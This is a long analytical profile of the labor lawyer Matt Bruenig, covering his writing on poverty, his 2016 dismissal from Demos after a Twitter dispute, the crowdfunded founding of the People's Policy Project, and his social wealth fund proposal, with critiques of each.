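# The career of Matt Bruenig, labor lawyer and founder of the People's Policy Project

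## Legal training, the labor board and early writing on poverty, to early 2016

Matt Bruenig (born 1988) is an American labor lawyer and a writer on poverty, welfare and public ownership. In 2017 he founded the People's Policy Project (3P), a small socialist-leaning think tank funded mainly by monthly donations from individuals. He made his name in welfare policy through a blog he wrote in his spare time, first as a law student and then while working a government job.

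A think tank produces research and policy proposals and promotes them to lawmakers and journalists. Large corporations and foundations fund most think tanks, according to the People's Policy Project, which has an interest in the contrast with itself. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that runs union elections and enforces the law on organizing and collective bargaining in most private workplaces. Under a 1935 act, its members decide two kinds of cases, according to a USAJOBS job notice. Unfair labor practice cases cover violations such as firing someone for organizing, and representation cases determine whether a group of workers gets a union. Georgetown Law's *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB* explains that the Board needs at least three members to hear cases, propose rules or issue authoritative readings of labor law. Staff lawyers under the members handle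 the daily legal work.

### Studies and the labor board

The fullest record of Bruenig's training is a short biography in the Peggy Browning Fund's *Educating Law Students on the Rights and Needs of Workers* (2013), a booklet introducing the fund's summer fellows in labor law. His father worked in a Texas warehouse, where he was a shop steward for the Teamsters union. His mother cleaned houses and worked in low-paid retail. The biography gives their jobs as his reason for going into labor law. At the University of Oklahoma, where he studied philosophy and Black studies, he helped found and run a chapter of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student group, and led a campus living-wage campaign. He also interned for the politicians Dennis Kucinich and Ralph Nader.

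He then studied law at Boston University. By the spring of 2013 he had interned at Jobs with Justice, a workers' rights group, and worked for the Machinists union through a summer program for law students run by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. He spent the summer of 2013 at the Washington office of the Service Employees International Union on a Peggy Browning Fellowship. He received his law degree in 2014.

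The NLRB hired Bruenig as a lawyer straight out of law school. Paul Campos, a law professor who had quarreled with him online, reported this in May 2016 in a hostile Lawyers, Guns & Money post, *If lawyers make too much money why is Matt Bruenig panhandling*. Campos described the Board as Bruenig's current day job and put the pay of an entry-level NLRB lawyer at around $70,000. Bruenig's own account a year later also has him going from law school to the Board, with part-time blogging on the side. His published biographies give no job title more exact than "lawyer" and don't mention his office or the dates he started and left. He was there in May 2016, and by August 2017 he was referring to it as a past job.

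### From a personal blog to Demos

Bruenig had begun writing earlier, on a personal site. *Education reform will not fix poverty or inequality* (March 2012), which he wrote as a law student, criticized the movement to close the gap in test results between rich and poor pupils. He suspected that the real problem was economic inequality, not bad schools or teachers, and asked what exactly the reforms would achieve even if they worked.

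He opened a Twitter account when he started the blog and had a couple of hundred followers after a year or so. He says a few prominent people then noticed him and magazines began to take his work. In April 2013 The Atlantic published his reply to Margaret Thatcher's charge that the left would rather have the poor poorer so long as the rich were less rich. He wrote that the charge assumes left-wing policies cannot raise the incomes of the poor, and that comparisons between countries generally suggest they can. An early author's note at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, lists his own blog, The Atlantic, The American Prospect and Policy Shop, the blog of the left-leaning New York think tank Demos. He wrote for Demos part time from about 2013 until May 2016, when it dropped him over his conduct on Twitter.

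In 2014 Bruenig, who was about to become a lawyer, argued that lawyers earned far too much, citing a median of $113,000, and that the country should loosen its licensing rules and flood the market with new lawyers. Campos objected that the median left out the many self-employed lawyers, and that solo practitioners averaged $49,000. He also assumed that Bruenig wanted to make legal help cheaper, but Bruenig answered, "I just want lawyers to make less money," as Lawyers, Guns & Money later quoted him. Although Campos had the stronger case on the numbers, the exchange shows that Bruenig's concern in those years was the distribution of income itself.

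### Why market income cannot end poverty

His central argument in these years starts with market income, which is income from work and property, such as wages, rent and dividends, before taxes and government benefits. People with no job and no property get none, including most children and many old people, disabled people, students, carers and unemployed people. Many of them live on a relative's wage, but an employer does not pay a worker more because she has had a third child or her father has moved in. A family can therefore fall below the poverty line without anyone's pay changing. Better jobs help people who have jobs, but everyone else's income has to come from transfers, which are money the government pays to people without buying anything from them, such as a pension or a child benefit.

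In Bruenig's account, old age, disability, unemployment and children can affect anyone and do affect many people at some point, so a rich country should expect them and pay for them. He did not think of non-workers as a separate class of person.

Transfers are broadly either universal or means-tested. A universal benefit goes to everyone in a category, such as all children, whatever their income. A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or assets fall below a set level. It costs less, but people have to prove that they are poor, and some who qualify never manage to.

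Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from the other side of the debate. In December 2015 a working group from the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, and the conservative American Enterprise Institute released a joint plan against poverty built on education, work and marriage. Yet the plan's history of poverty, in the chapter published in Brookings (2016), attributes the long fall in poverty among the elderly to a transfer: "the entire reason for the decline is Social Security." Child poverty reached 14 percent in 1969, stayed above that level through 2014, and averaged nearly 20 percent from 1970 on. The United States had no general cash benefit for children in those decades. Family structure also changed over the period, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cash benefits, but the contrast is what Bruenig's account would predict.

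He went after the plan before it was out. In *Why Education Does Not Fix Poverty* (2015), which he posted at Demos the day before the launch, he promised to attack all three of its themes and began with the one he thought weakest. The case for education looks like simple arithmetic. Adults with more schooling have lower poverty rates, so if more adults move into the better-schooled groups, overall poverty should fall. Bruenig pointed out that the country had already tried this. He took census figures for 1991 and 2014 and compared them:

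| Highest schooling | Change in share of adults (points) | Change in the group's poverty rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | −9.0 | +3.7 |
| High school | −6.5 | +4.6 |
| Some college, no degree | not stated | +4.1 |
| Associate degree | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | +8.3 | +2.1 |
| Higher degree | +4.8 | +1.7 |
| All adults | n/a | +1.1 |

Schooling rose a great deal and adult poverty rose slightly. People without a high school diploma had made up 48.3 percent of poor adults in 1991; by 2014 they made up 28.2 percent. (The shares do not quite balance. The three gains add up to 17 points and the two losses to 15.5, so either one figure is off or the "some college" group shrank, which his text denies. The main result survives either way.)

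Bruenig gave three reasons. First, more diplomas do not create more good jobs, so employers start asking for a degree where a high school certificate used to be enough. Second, a degree may work largely as a signal that helps employers rank applicants, without making anybody more productive. Third, a degree does not stop people from growing old, falling ill or having children, all of which can keep them from working.

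The post circulated widely for a think-tank blog entry. Brad DeLong, a left-of-center economist, excerpted it in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, who has long held that degrees are mostly signals, summarized it approvingly at Econlib (2015).

The rise in every group's poverty rate is partly an artifact of people moving between groups. If the best-off high school dropouts of one generation finish school in the next, they leave the bottom group poorer on average and may pull down the average of the group they join, even though no one's income has fallen. Had the 1991 mix of schooling stayed in place while each group's rate rose as it did, adult poverty would have gone up by roughly 3 to 4 points instead of 1.1. A defender of education can credit schooling with the difference, while Bruenig can answer that the rates rose because so many more people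 held the same certificates. His figures don't show which explanation is right. They show that more schooling is not enough to reduce poverty, but they don't support his stronger claim that its effect on poverty was "totally nonexistent".

A smaller problem is that Bruenig used the official poverty measure, which ignores taxes, tax credits and in-kind benefits such as food stamps. He conceded that the measure was deeply flawed but thought the flaws didn't matter here, because education is supposed to work by raising market income. However, the official measure counts cash benefits such as Social Security, so it doesn't measure market income either.

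The more serious reply is that education can still help individuals. In 2024 the poverty rate among Americans aged 25 and over was 23.1 percent for those without a high school diploma and 4.1 percent for those with a bachelor's degree, according to UC Davis' *How does level of education relate to poverty?*. That gap matters to anyone deciding whether to stay in school, even if some of it is signaling. Bruenig gets partial support from modeling that the economists Brad Hershbein, Melissa Kearney and Lawrence Summers did months before his post. They found that more education would improve the lives and prospects of working-class Americans but do little about inequality, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Work coauthored by Brad Hershbein* (2015).

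He had already criticized the "success sequence" in an August 2015 Demos post. The sequence is the advice to finish school, work full time, and marry before having children, and its advocates, several of them at Brookings, point out that very few people who do all three are poor. Bruenig's title called the idea "extremely misleading and impossible to code". In his view it is misleading because it mostly restates that people with full-time jobs are seldom poor, then gives marriage some of the credit. A single adult working forty hours a week all year at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 earns $15,080, which was enough to clear the 2015 poverty line of a little over $12,000 without the other two steps. The sequence is impossible to code because the annual census survey behind the poverty rate records whether a parent is married now, but not whether the wedding came before the first child.

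Marriage can help a family avoid poverty, since a second adult can bring in a second wage and share the rent. But the evidence on work is harder to reconcile with Bruenig's view. The Brookings chapter's figures show that poverty among single-mother families fell from 40 percent in 1991 to 28 percent in 2000, a period when single mothers took jobs in large numbers. The official measure leaves out tax credits, so the larger credits of the 1990s cannot directly explain the drop, and wages must account for a good part of it. Bruenig would count these mothers among the carers, and market income considerably reduced their poverty, though more than a quarter of these families were still poor at the peak of the boom. Much of the dispute is about whether the country should expect a mother raising small children alone to earn a wage.

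### Free college

Bruenig's concern with who gets the money also put him at odds with much of his own side on college tuition. In November 2013, after the writer Aaron Bady argued that a public university that charges tuition is public in name only, the blog Student Activism (2013) called Bruenig the most vociferous of those who saw free tuition as a giveaway to the wealthy. He made the case at length in "The Case Against Free College", a fall 2015 essay for the left-wing quarterly Dissent that The New Republic also ran.

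Its main evidence is attendance. At age nineteen, about 20 percent of children from the poorest 2 percent of families were in college, against about 90 percent from the richest 2 percent, and the rate climbed almost in a straight line between them. Poor students also went to cheaper colleges, and existing aid already covered their tuition. At public colleges the poorest quarter of students paid nothing on net and received an average of $3,080 a year toward living costs at two-year institutions, or $2,320 at four-year ones. Most of the new money would thus go to families further up. Nor did he accept that graduates were a hurting class. Young people with bachelor's degrees had median incomes $17,500 above those of high school graduates, while the median debt of a graduate from a four-year public college was slightly over $10,000, so one year's advantage would clear it. (That comparison says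 little about students who borrow and then drop out. He allowed that some groups, especially at for-profit colleges, were in real trouble.)

Bruenig favors universal benefits, and free college is one, but he objected to it because, as he later explained, student benefits do nothing for people who are not students. How egalitarian a universal benefit is depends on whom it covers. A child benefit reaches every poor family with children, while free college would have missed most young people from poor families because they were not in college. He disliked the campaigners' rhetoric even more than the cost. They said that students had earned free tuition by working hard, which implies that people who never enrolled deserve less.

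*Dissent* printed two replies alongside the essay, and Ross quotes both at length in *Debating Free Higher Education*. The sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom accepted nearly all of the distributional point but said she did not care, because the campaign had revived the idea of higher education as a public good, which mattered more to her than the limited number of poor students it would help. Mike Konczal, a writer on economic policy, answered that public colleges exist to close the gap between elite and mass education, and that as states withdrew funding, for-profit schools had moved in and left many poor people with lifelong debts.

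The strongest reply came from outside the magazine, from Sara Goldrick-Rab, a scholar of college costs whom Ross also quotes. She argued that means-tested aid had stopped working, since the very poorest could not get through the bureaucracy and the middle class got only loans. Bruenig's figures are weak here because his average net tuition of zero covers only the poor students who enrolled, not those who saw the listed price or the forms and gave up. He had allowed that free tuition would draw in some more poor students, but he thought richer families would still collect most of the money. Attendance was 20 percent among the poor and 90 percent among the rich, so the gap would have to narrow a lot before that changed.

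Bruenig did not oppose free college outright. In *The Argument for Free College* (2015), an October post on his own site, he offered its supporters better arguments than the ones they were using. He argued that it was cheap, at $60 to $80 billion a year by the highest estimates, or less than half a percent of national income. It might also tie richer families to the welfare state if it were presented openly as welfare and paid out by the same agency that supports everyone else. And it would relieve parents of one worry when they already had to juggle retirement accounts, college savings plans, health insurance and whatever leave they could get when a child was born. He called that juggling "kind of hellish" and thought relief from it was one of the most underrated benefits of a welfare state.

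## Losing the Demos job and founding a crowdfunded think tank, 2016–2017

Bruenig lost his job at Demos in May 2016, after a Twitter quarrel that grew out of that year's Democratic presidential primary. Hillary Clinton was close to winning the nomination, but her rival Bernie Sanders, a senator who calls himself a democratic socialist, was far more popular with young voters. Bruenig was among Sanders's more vocal supporters online.

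### The tweets of May 19

According to Fox News, the quarrel began with Joan Walsh, a pro-Clinton columnist who had written an unflattering article about Sanders supporters for The Nation, a left-wing magazine. Bruenig objected more broadly to how she talked about the young ones. In an article for In These Times, "Joan Walsh to Young Bernie Sanders Supporters: Get Off My Lawn", he criticized her for portraying them as barely old enough to shave.

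On Thursday, May 19, he accused her on Twitter of "pathetic ageism against young people". Neera Tanden then joined in on Walsh's side. Tanden was president of the Center for American Progress (CAP), a large center-left think tank with close ties to the Clintons, and a likely candidate for a senior White House job if Clinton won. Her contribution was mild: "Good to know this stuff isn't just for me!" (Fox News has her entering the exchange on Friday, but the replies to her carry Thursday's date.)

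Kevin Drum collected Bruenig's replies for Mother Jones (2016). One was about "the geriatrics who worked to starve my mother of cash assistance". Another began "Scumbag Neera uses welfare when she needs it" and accused her of taking it away from others. In a third, Bruenig wrote that nobody gets to run CAP without starving some poor mothers. Tanden was 45, and Drum thought it a bit two-faced to complain of ageism and then call someone a geriatric.

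Demos quickly apologized to both women on Twitter. It called Bruenig's judgment and demeanor unacceptable and said it was dealing with the matter internally. On Friday, May 20, it announced that he and Demos were parting ways.

### The welfare law behind the insult

The line about cash assistance refers to a law that President Bill Clinton signed in 1996. Until then, the federal government had shared the cost of cash aid for every poor family that qualified, however many there were. Most were single mothers and their children. The law instead gave each state a fixed yearly sum. It also required many parents to work or prepare for work, and it barred states from using the federal money to support most families for more than five years in total. It was close to the worst law a Democratic president could have signed for someone who thought that people without market income need transfers. In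 his tweet, Bruenig counted his own mother among the people it had hurt.

Tanden is much harder to connect to the law. Her family had relied on welfare when she was growing up, and she denied ever having supported the 1996 changes. Drum found the denial believable because she was in law school during the debate, and he then checked it in Nexis, a newspaper archive. He searched for her name in the 1990s and got twelve results: a 1992 notice of a student leadership award and eleven press releases from the 1996 Clinton–Gore campaign that listed her as a contact. A quicker search from 2000 on turned up mostly material on health care. The closest result to a statement on welfare was a 2014 interview in which she criticized Republican cuts to food stamps and said she would not be where she was without such programs.

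She was associated with the law through her work to re-elect the president who signed it and her later job in his administration. A newspaper archive can't show what she thought in private, but Bruenig had accused her of working to take the money away, and his tweets gave no evidence of that.

### Harassment or discipline

Demos said it had dropped him over more than the word "scumbag". In a statement quoted by Mother Jones, it said that several people had emailed after the apology, and that their emails showed how often he had been at the center of controversies over "online harassment of people with whom he disagrees". Demos called this a pattern far outside its code of conduct. It said that after several conversations, the two sides had "agreed to disagree on the value of the attack mode on Twitter". It said the problem was "a pattern of tone and conduct, not his chosen targets" or his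 ideas.

Bruenig's supporters did not believe Demos's explanation for firing him. The journalist Glenn Greenwald said Demos had fired a writer for fighting with a key Clinton ally, and called this a way of enforcing discipline "under the guise of 'civility'". *The Bruenig Firing*, published by Common Dreams on May 25, described an organized effort by liberals to get him fired and argued that demands for politeness mainly protect people who already have power.

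The most careful version of the critics' case came in June from the political theorist Corey Robin, after the news site Vox suspended another left-wing writer over a tweet that encouraged riots. In *8 Quick Thoughts on the Emmett Rensin Suspension*, Robin pointed out that fewer than 200 people were arrested or jailed for their beliefs in the McCarthy era. He put the share of the workforce that faced investigation, dismissal or other discipline at 20 to 40 percent. Because most of the repression came through employers, the reply that Demos is not the government does not address his concern. Robin did not claim that the two cases amounted to McCarthyism, and he thought the American left was too weak to be worth a purge. One reader objected in a comment that he had passed over the harassment allegations, which were the reason Demos gave.

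The tweets, the apology and the statement are public, but Demos did not publish the emails, and Drum noted at the time that no outsider had seen them. Slate later printed a passage from one, by the feminist writer Sady Doyle. She alleged that Bruenig was aggressive himself and also a "ringleader" whose followers harassed people he had singled out, most often women and people of color. In the passage, she refers to widespread reports but does not describe a particular case. Common Dreams, which is scathing about Doyle, conceded that it was unclear whether her email had influenced Demos.

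The critics' evidence also has gaps. Greenwald showed that Tanden was powerful and that Demos had not answered an email he sent that day. Neither he nor Robin produced evidence that she or CAP had asked for the dismissal. Tanden told the news site Gawker that she found the situation unfortunate, credited Bruenig with contributions to the debate on poverty and said she would welcome a discussion of ideas with him. Demos had published his writing on economics for three years, including his attack on the joint plan from Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, so it evidently tolerated his opinions.

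The two explanations are more compatible than either side allowed. By its own account, Demos apologized to Tanden and Walsh before it learned how far the pattern went. Something about this exchange therefore prompted Demos to act, and it is hard to believe that Tanden's position played no part. The emails came afterwards and may have been damning. Drum wrote that he would normally consider the tweets a non-firing offense, provided the writer admitted a problem and promised to rein it in, but he gathered from the statement that Bruenig had refused. If Demos's account was accurate, Drum wrote, it was hard to see how it could have kept him.

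### The fundraiser and the silence

Bruenig gave his own account on a fundraising page titled *The Bruenig Bailout*. He wrote that he had "a little gig" at Demos until he lost it "due to my rude tweets at Neera Tanden", and he called the situation unfair. He did not mention the emails or a pattern of conduct, and he did not claim that Tanden had asked for his removal.

On the fundraising page, Bruenig also explained that he and his wife were expecting a child and that he had counted on the Demos income to pay for leave and child care. Campos mocked the appeal and pointed to Bruenig's salary as a full-time lawyer at the NLRB. However, federal employees had no paid parental leave in 2016, so a new father at the Board who wanted time off had to use up his vacation or go without pay. Bruenig had been writing about this gap in the American welfare state for years. Donations came in so fast that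 he closed the page after three hours and directed later donors to another man's appeal.

He then went quiet. Robin took this as a sign that the sanction had worked, and asked why nobody had heard from Bruenig since. Readers replied that his Twitter account was gone and his personal site was down, and one guessed that he was afraid of losing his main job as a lawyer. The Bruenigs gave a lighter account in a Washington Monthly profile (2018), in which his wife, the columnist Elizabeth Bruenig, said the two of them had gone to "Twitter boot camp" with her as the drill sergeant. Robin's explanation and hers are similar, since a family that has just lost one income over a few tweets has good reason to be careful with the other.

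Drum had predicted that any think tank that hired Bruenig in the future would ask him for a promise about his tone. Bruenig did not have to make that promise to an employer because he founded his own think tank, the People's Policy Project.

### Why he wanted a new institution

In interviews around the launch of 3P in August 2017, Bruenig said the Democratic primary had led him to found it and didn't mention his dismissal. He said he had watched center-left policy groups in Washington and New York back Clinton, which left Sanders with no real policy support. He concluded that someone like Sanders could not succeed without a new institution to work out the details. In February 2017, when Keith Ellison, the left's candidate, lost the race to chair the Democratic National Committee, Bruenig had already written that the left should put its energy into "organizing under alternative institutions".

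Bruenig chose a think tank over a job with a lawmaker because he thought much of the work of writing laws happens outside Congress, though people assume congressional staff do it. He did not expect to persuade anybody in 2017, with Republicans in control of the White House and both chambers. He wanted to get the policies right in advance, so that they would be ready if the balance of power changed in 2020 or 2024. He thought that change would come from social movements, not policy papers.

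Bruenig told Roll Call, in *People's Policy Project Wants to Change the Think Tank World*, that existing think tanks ran from the center-left to the far right, with "nothing to the left of that". He said most Democratic voters supported single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone, but it had no policy support among these institutions. He blamed the beliefs of the people who run them, but "especially the donors".

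He overstated the first point. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a small Washington think tank well to the left of CAP, had existed since 1999. But no think tank to CAP's left had a budget close to CAP's, which is tens of millions of dollars a year.

Bruenig's claim about donors is harder to judge. He didn't cite a case of a funder stopping a paper on single-payer, though funders seldom need to do so if they choose whom to fund. But if the leaders of these institutes sincerely prefer more moderate plans, as he also believed, different donors might not change much. In February 2018 CAP published a universal coverage plan called Medicare Extra for All. It was not single-payer, because employers could keep their own insurance, but an institute of the kind he described had still moved a long way left within months without giving up its large donors. Pressure from voters and candidates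 may have mattered more than he thought.

That result also suits him in a way. He told Roll Call that he would be happy if 3P could "prod" the large center-left think tanks into using their greater resources on the kind of policies it was promoting.

### Money and staff

Bruenig posted his appeal for funding on May 1, 2017, on Patreon, a website where people pay podcasters, musicians and artists a few dollars a month. He hoped for $1,000 a month, which would have covered little beyond his own writing for the site. The first payout arrived on June 1, and the People's Policy Project website opened on August 7. Roll Call reported that 1,434 patrons were giving $7,678 a month by August 9.

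The article reports an average pledge of $5.23, but those two figures work out to $5.35. An average of $5.23 would fit a total of $7,500, so it may come from a slightly earlier count. 3P asks for $5 to $15 a month, and an average so close to $5 means nearly everyone gave the minimum. About 50 people giving $15 and the rest giving $5 would produce the August total almost exactly.

That total comes to about $92,000 a year. If 3P received the same share from Patreon as it does today, it would have had roughly $83,000 left before Bruenig paid any outside writers. That is a little more than Campos estimated a new NLRB lawyer earned. By 2018 income had risen to about $10,000 a month.

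During the pandemic the business also took a federal loan under the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent to small employers and forgave the debt if they spent enough of the money on wages. ProPublica's database of these loans lists the borrower as Bruenig LLC, a private company. Such companies don't normally file the public accounts required of American charities, so there is no yearly record of 3P's income and spending. The known figures come mostly from Patreon and the press.

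3P now also collects pledges through ActBlue, a payment service that Democratic campaigns and left-leaning groups use. 3P says it receives about 96 cents of each dollar pledged there, compared with about 90 cents on Patreon, and it recommends ActBlue to anyone who wants to give efficiently. The difference is 30 cents on a $5 pledge, and would have been about $460 a month on the August 2017 total.

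Bruenig told Roll Call that he would use the money to pay freelancers for papers and explanatory videos, and that he might hire full-time staff for writing, legislative work or press work if funding kept growing. The first paper would cover long-term care, such as nursing for elderly and disabled people, which he thought most single-payer proposals overlooked.

The freelance part of the plan worked, and by 2018 Bruenig had published a long paper on housing by two outside authors. But Washington Monthly called 3P a one-man think tank that year, and in 2020 the journalist Matthew Yglesias still described it as essentially a one-man show. Bruenig remains its president, and it does not take interns.

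### How independent is it?

The People's Policy Project describes its work as "untainted by the compromises typically demanded by monied interests", and adds that it is not Walmart's Policy Project or the Gates Foundation's. The claim holds as far as single donors go. In August 2017 a patron who gave $15 a month supplied about 0.2 percent of the income, so losing one would have made little difference, whereas a foundation that pays for a third of a think tank's budget can put much more pressure on its director. Bruenig clearly thought the usual model distorted people's politics. "Going into the nonprofit world is a straight march to the center," he told Inside Philanthropy in 2019.

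Bruenig did not rule out larger donations. He told Roll Call that if small donations stalled, he might look elsewhere, though he would be "very careful about who we take money from". He had labor unions in mind, because they already give a lot to causes like his and he found them less problematic than other donors. But some unions have bargained for good health plans that single-payer would replace, so their money could have come with conditions on the first subject 3P planned to cover. 3P still describes itself as funded by small donors.

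The greater risk is that the small donors could leave together. No single patron matters, but most found Bruenig in the same place and for the same reasons. He said he turned to his Twitter followers because he didn't expect to get big donors. In 2017 he had about 250,000 followers, and roughly one patron for every 175 of them. He also planned to write regular posts tied to the daily news alongside papers that took two or three months, so that "interest can be maintained". A think tank that lives on monthly pledges probably can't be boring for a while the way one with a five-year grant can. Being combative, the habit Demos had objected to, may also help it, since fights attract attention online.

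In the launch interviews, Bruenig talked about the pull of large donors but not the pull of subscribers. In 2018 he repeatedly criticized plans for a job guarantee as muddled, although Sanders and many of his supporters had taken up the idea. Under a job guarantee, the government would offer work to anyone who wants it. His criticism is some evidence that he wasn't writing to please his subscribers. But they may enjoy watching him argue with his own side, and without yearly accounts it is impossible to tell whether an unpopular position has ever cost him money.

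The crowdfunding model would be hard to sustain without him. By 2020 he and his wife also had a podcast that brought in about $9,000 a month from listeners, according to Bloomberg News, so his second source of income also depended on people wanting to hear from him. He still had a government salary when he disappeared from Twitter in the summer of 2016, but after 2017 a silence of the same length would have put the think tank's income at risk.

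## The main papers of the People's Policy Project, 2017–2022

Bruenig's early writing was mostly about people who had neither work nor property, the two sources of market income. His best-known proposal at 3P was to give everyone some property by having the federal government build up a social wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of stocks, bonds and other assets whose returns go to the public. He outlined the idea in a New York Times article in November 2017 and developed it in a paper the following August.

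### The American Solidarity Fund

In the Times article, which UnHerd quoted, Bruenig wrote that the average wealth of the top 1 percent had grown by $4.9 million in a decade, while the average for everyone else had fallen by about $4,500. In *Social Wealth Fund for America*, he added that wealth had not been broadly shared in the past either. In 1962 the bottom 40 percent of families owned 0.3 percent of the country's wealth. Differences between groups did not explain the concentration, because in virtually every group he checked, by race, age or schooling, the richest tenth owned about three-quarters of the group's wealth and the bottom third owned none.

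Bruenig called his proposed fund the American Solidarity Fund and listed five ways to fill it. The government could accept donations, hand over land and buildings it already owns, levy taxes, borrow money to invest, or have the Federal Reserve buy stocks when it creates money. He expected little from donations or existing property.

Most of the taxes would fall on capital. Listed American companies were worth $32.1 trillion at the end of 2017, so a one-time tax of 3 percent on their market value would bring in about $1 trillion. A company could pay in cash or by issuing new shares to the fund. Issuing shares would slightly reduce its existing shareholders' stakes. A yearly tax of perhaps 0.5 percent would follow, along with taxes on mergers and initial public offerings and a much heavier inheritance tax. Bruenig would also abolish tax breaks for homeowners, investors and retirement savers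 that cost $515 billion a year.

The borrowing plan would probably do worse in practice than Bruenig calculated. He found that the government paid an average of 3.17 percent on one-year debt between 1990 and 2017, while large American stocks returned 11.3 percent. Investing a borrowed $1 trillion every year would have earned $2.275 trillion over the period. But much of the gap between those rates is compensation for risk. Those stocks lost 37 percent in 2008, so the fund would have lost about $370 billion that year and still owed the debt. Bruenig wanted the fund to borrow less when stocks looked expensive, but that is hard to judge at the time.

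Every citizen over 17 would hold one share, which they could not sell and which would return to the fund when they died. Bruenig left children out because he wanted their families to receive a separate child allowance. He would have preferred to leave out retired people too, since they have Social Security, but thought they were too large a voting bloc. Owners could watch the value of their share on a website like a brokerage's, which he admitted was "partially a communications gimmick".

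The fund's returns would pay for a universal basic dividend, an equal cash payment to each shareholder. Bruenig suggested paying out about 4 percent of the fund's average value over the previous five years, so that one bad year on the stock market would not cut the payment sharply. If the fund's average value were $10 trillion, the payout would be $400 billion, or about $1,540 a year for each of 260 million people, roughly the adult population. The one-time 3 percent tax would provide a tenth of that $10 trillion, enough to pay each person about $154 a year.

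The Treasury would own the company that manages the fund, appoint the board and write the rules, but stay out of daily investment decisions. The hardest question was how the fund should use its votes as a shareholder. The economist Dean Baker wanted the fund not to vote, which Bruenig considered a serious mistake because the richest shareholders would then control every company. The legal scholars Lynn Stout and Sergio Gramitto wanted citizens to vote online or lend their votes to a group they trusted. Bruenig slightly preferred to have the Treasury issue voting guidelines, for instance on executive pay, at least in the early years.

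### Alaska and Norway

Bruenig took the idea of the dividend from Alaska, which puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund and has paid its residents, children included, a yearly dividend since 1982. At the end of 2017 the fund held just under $60 billion, and that year about 630,000 Alaskans received $1,100 each. Bruenig cited research by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part time. In a survey he quoted, 64 percent of Alaskans preferred a new state income tax to a smaller dividend.

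The $1,100 was less than the amount set by the legal formula because the legislature had overridden the formula. Under Bruenig's proposal, shareholders could not sell their shares, so they would have little protection if Congress reduced their payments in the same way.

Bruenig used Norway as a benchmark for scale. By his figures, the Norwegian state owned assets worth 271 percent of the country's yearly output in 2016, or about 59 percent of all the wealth in the country (76 percent excluding owner-occupied homes). The Chinese state owned 31 percent of the wealth in China. The United States would need a $54 trillion fund to match Norway, which uses its returns to support the government budget and does not pay them directly to residents.

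### Is Norway socialist?

Bruenig regards the fund as a form of market socialism, in which the public owns capital but companies still compete, set prices and pay wages. He traced the idea to 1910 and the Marxist economist Rudolf Hilferding. Its most famous version came from Rudolf Meidner, a Swedish trade union economist, who proposed that companies hand over new shares worth 20 percent of their profits each year to union-run funds. After about 25 years, the funds would hold majority stakes in the companies. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984. The funds had bought 7 percent of Swedish company stock by 1991, when a conservative government stopped the program.

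Bruenig thinks the many leftists who mourn Sweden's Meidner plan as the last serious attempt at democratic socialism should look at neighboring Norway. Norwegian public bodies own more than a third of the stock listed in Oslo, yet the country is rich, democratic and full of private businesses. He takes this as evidence that collective ownership does not ruin economies.

Critics reply that the Nordic countries are capitalist countries with high taxes. Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, told an American audience in 2015 that his country was a market economy, far from a socialist planned one. Bruenig's kind of socialism has no central plan, so this doesn't settle much. The make-up of Norway's wealth is a bigger problem for him. The largest Norwegian fund, which accounts for 241 of the 271 percentage points, invests only abroad, so almost nine-tenths of what the state owns is a claim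 on foreign companies and property, bought with oil money. Norway shows that an elected government can run an enormous portfolio honestly and cheaply. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a government came to own most of its own economy, as the US government would if the American fund grew as Bruenig hopes.

Bruenig conceded that Norway is an outlier. Its neighbors support his case for a large welfare state better than his case for public ownership. Some socialists also had doubts, and Jacobin's *Capital for the People?* (2018) asked whether social wealth funds bring socialism any closer.

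### Paying for the fund and controlling it

Norway and Alaska had oil to pay for their funds, while the United States would have to tax people who already own things. Kevin Drum complained in Mother Jones (2018) that the plan starts with a massive tax increase. Matthew Yglesias had argued, in a Vox article that the People's Policy Project (2017) quoted, that anyone who wants to redistribute stock market wealth can just raise taxes on dividends and capital gains. Mike Konczal, by then at the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, agreed in The Intercept's *A "Social Wealth Fund" Could be the Next Big Idea* (2018). He added that the fund would miss privately held companies such as Koch Industries, which a higher corporate income tax would reach.

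In a reply published by the People's Policy Project (2018), Bruenig said he wanted society to own the assets and never sell them, not to save money in order to spend it later. If the government raised $1 trillion and handed it out at once, each of 260 million people would get about $3,850. If it put the money in the fund, each would get about $154 a year, and level payments would take 25 years to add up to the same amount. Konczal's approach is better for someone who mainly wants poor people to have more money soon, but it does not address the objection to a small class owning nearly everything.

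The fund would also have to be huge to pay a dividend people could live on. Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who liked the proposal, estimated in Interfluidity's *SWF+UBD* that paying every adult $12,000 a year would take a fund of about $75 trillion, or some 80 percent of the country's net worth. He thought a fund large enough to pay an Alaska-sized dividend was possible in about a decade.

Some people who otherwise liked the idea worried about political control. The economist Roger Farmer wanted the government to buy only non-voting shares, according to Phenomenal World's *WEALTH BEGETS WEALTH*. The Economist's *A radical idea for reducing inequality deserves more attention* was sympathetic but warned that companies might face less market discipline with the state as a large owner, and that active ownership could invite corruption. Bruenig answered that there was no reason to expect very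 rich people to vote their shares better than an elected government would.

Waldman pointed out that this doesn't fully answer the objection, because critics may fear that politicians would use companies for favors and fashionable projects that serve neither the rich nor the public. This didn't trouble him much, since he thought the largest companies were already run much like government departments. But Bruenig's design offers little protection against such misuse. The Treasury would both appoint the board and write the voting guidelines, so a president with a grudge against a company would have an obvious way to act on it. The Democracy Collaborative's *Social Wealth Funds* recommends audits, regular reporting and insulation from short-term political pressure, and the American fund would need much more of that insulation.

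Konczal also worried that people who received dividends might start to support deregulating Wall Street or repealing environmental protections. The Economist thought workers might even come to feel differently about layoffs. Bruenig replied to Konczal that ending the conflict between capital and labor is the whole purpose of socialism, because the same people would then receive both wages and profits. That reply works for a fund that owns almost everything. But in a $10 trillion fund, a 10 percent rise in the dividend would be worth about $154 a year, and most profits would still go to the rich. A worker who supported layoffs for that amount would be making a mistake, though people do misjudge their interests.

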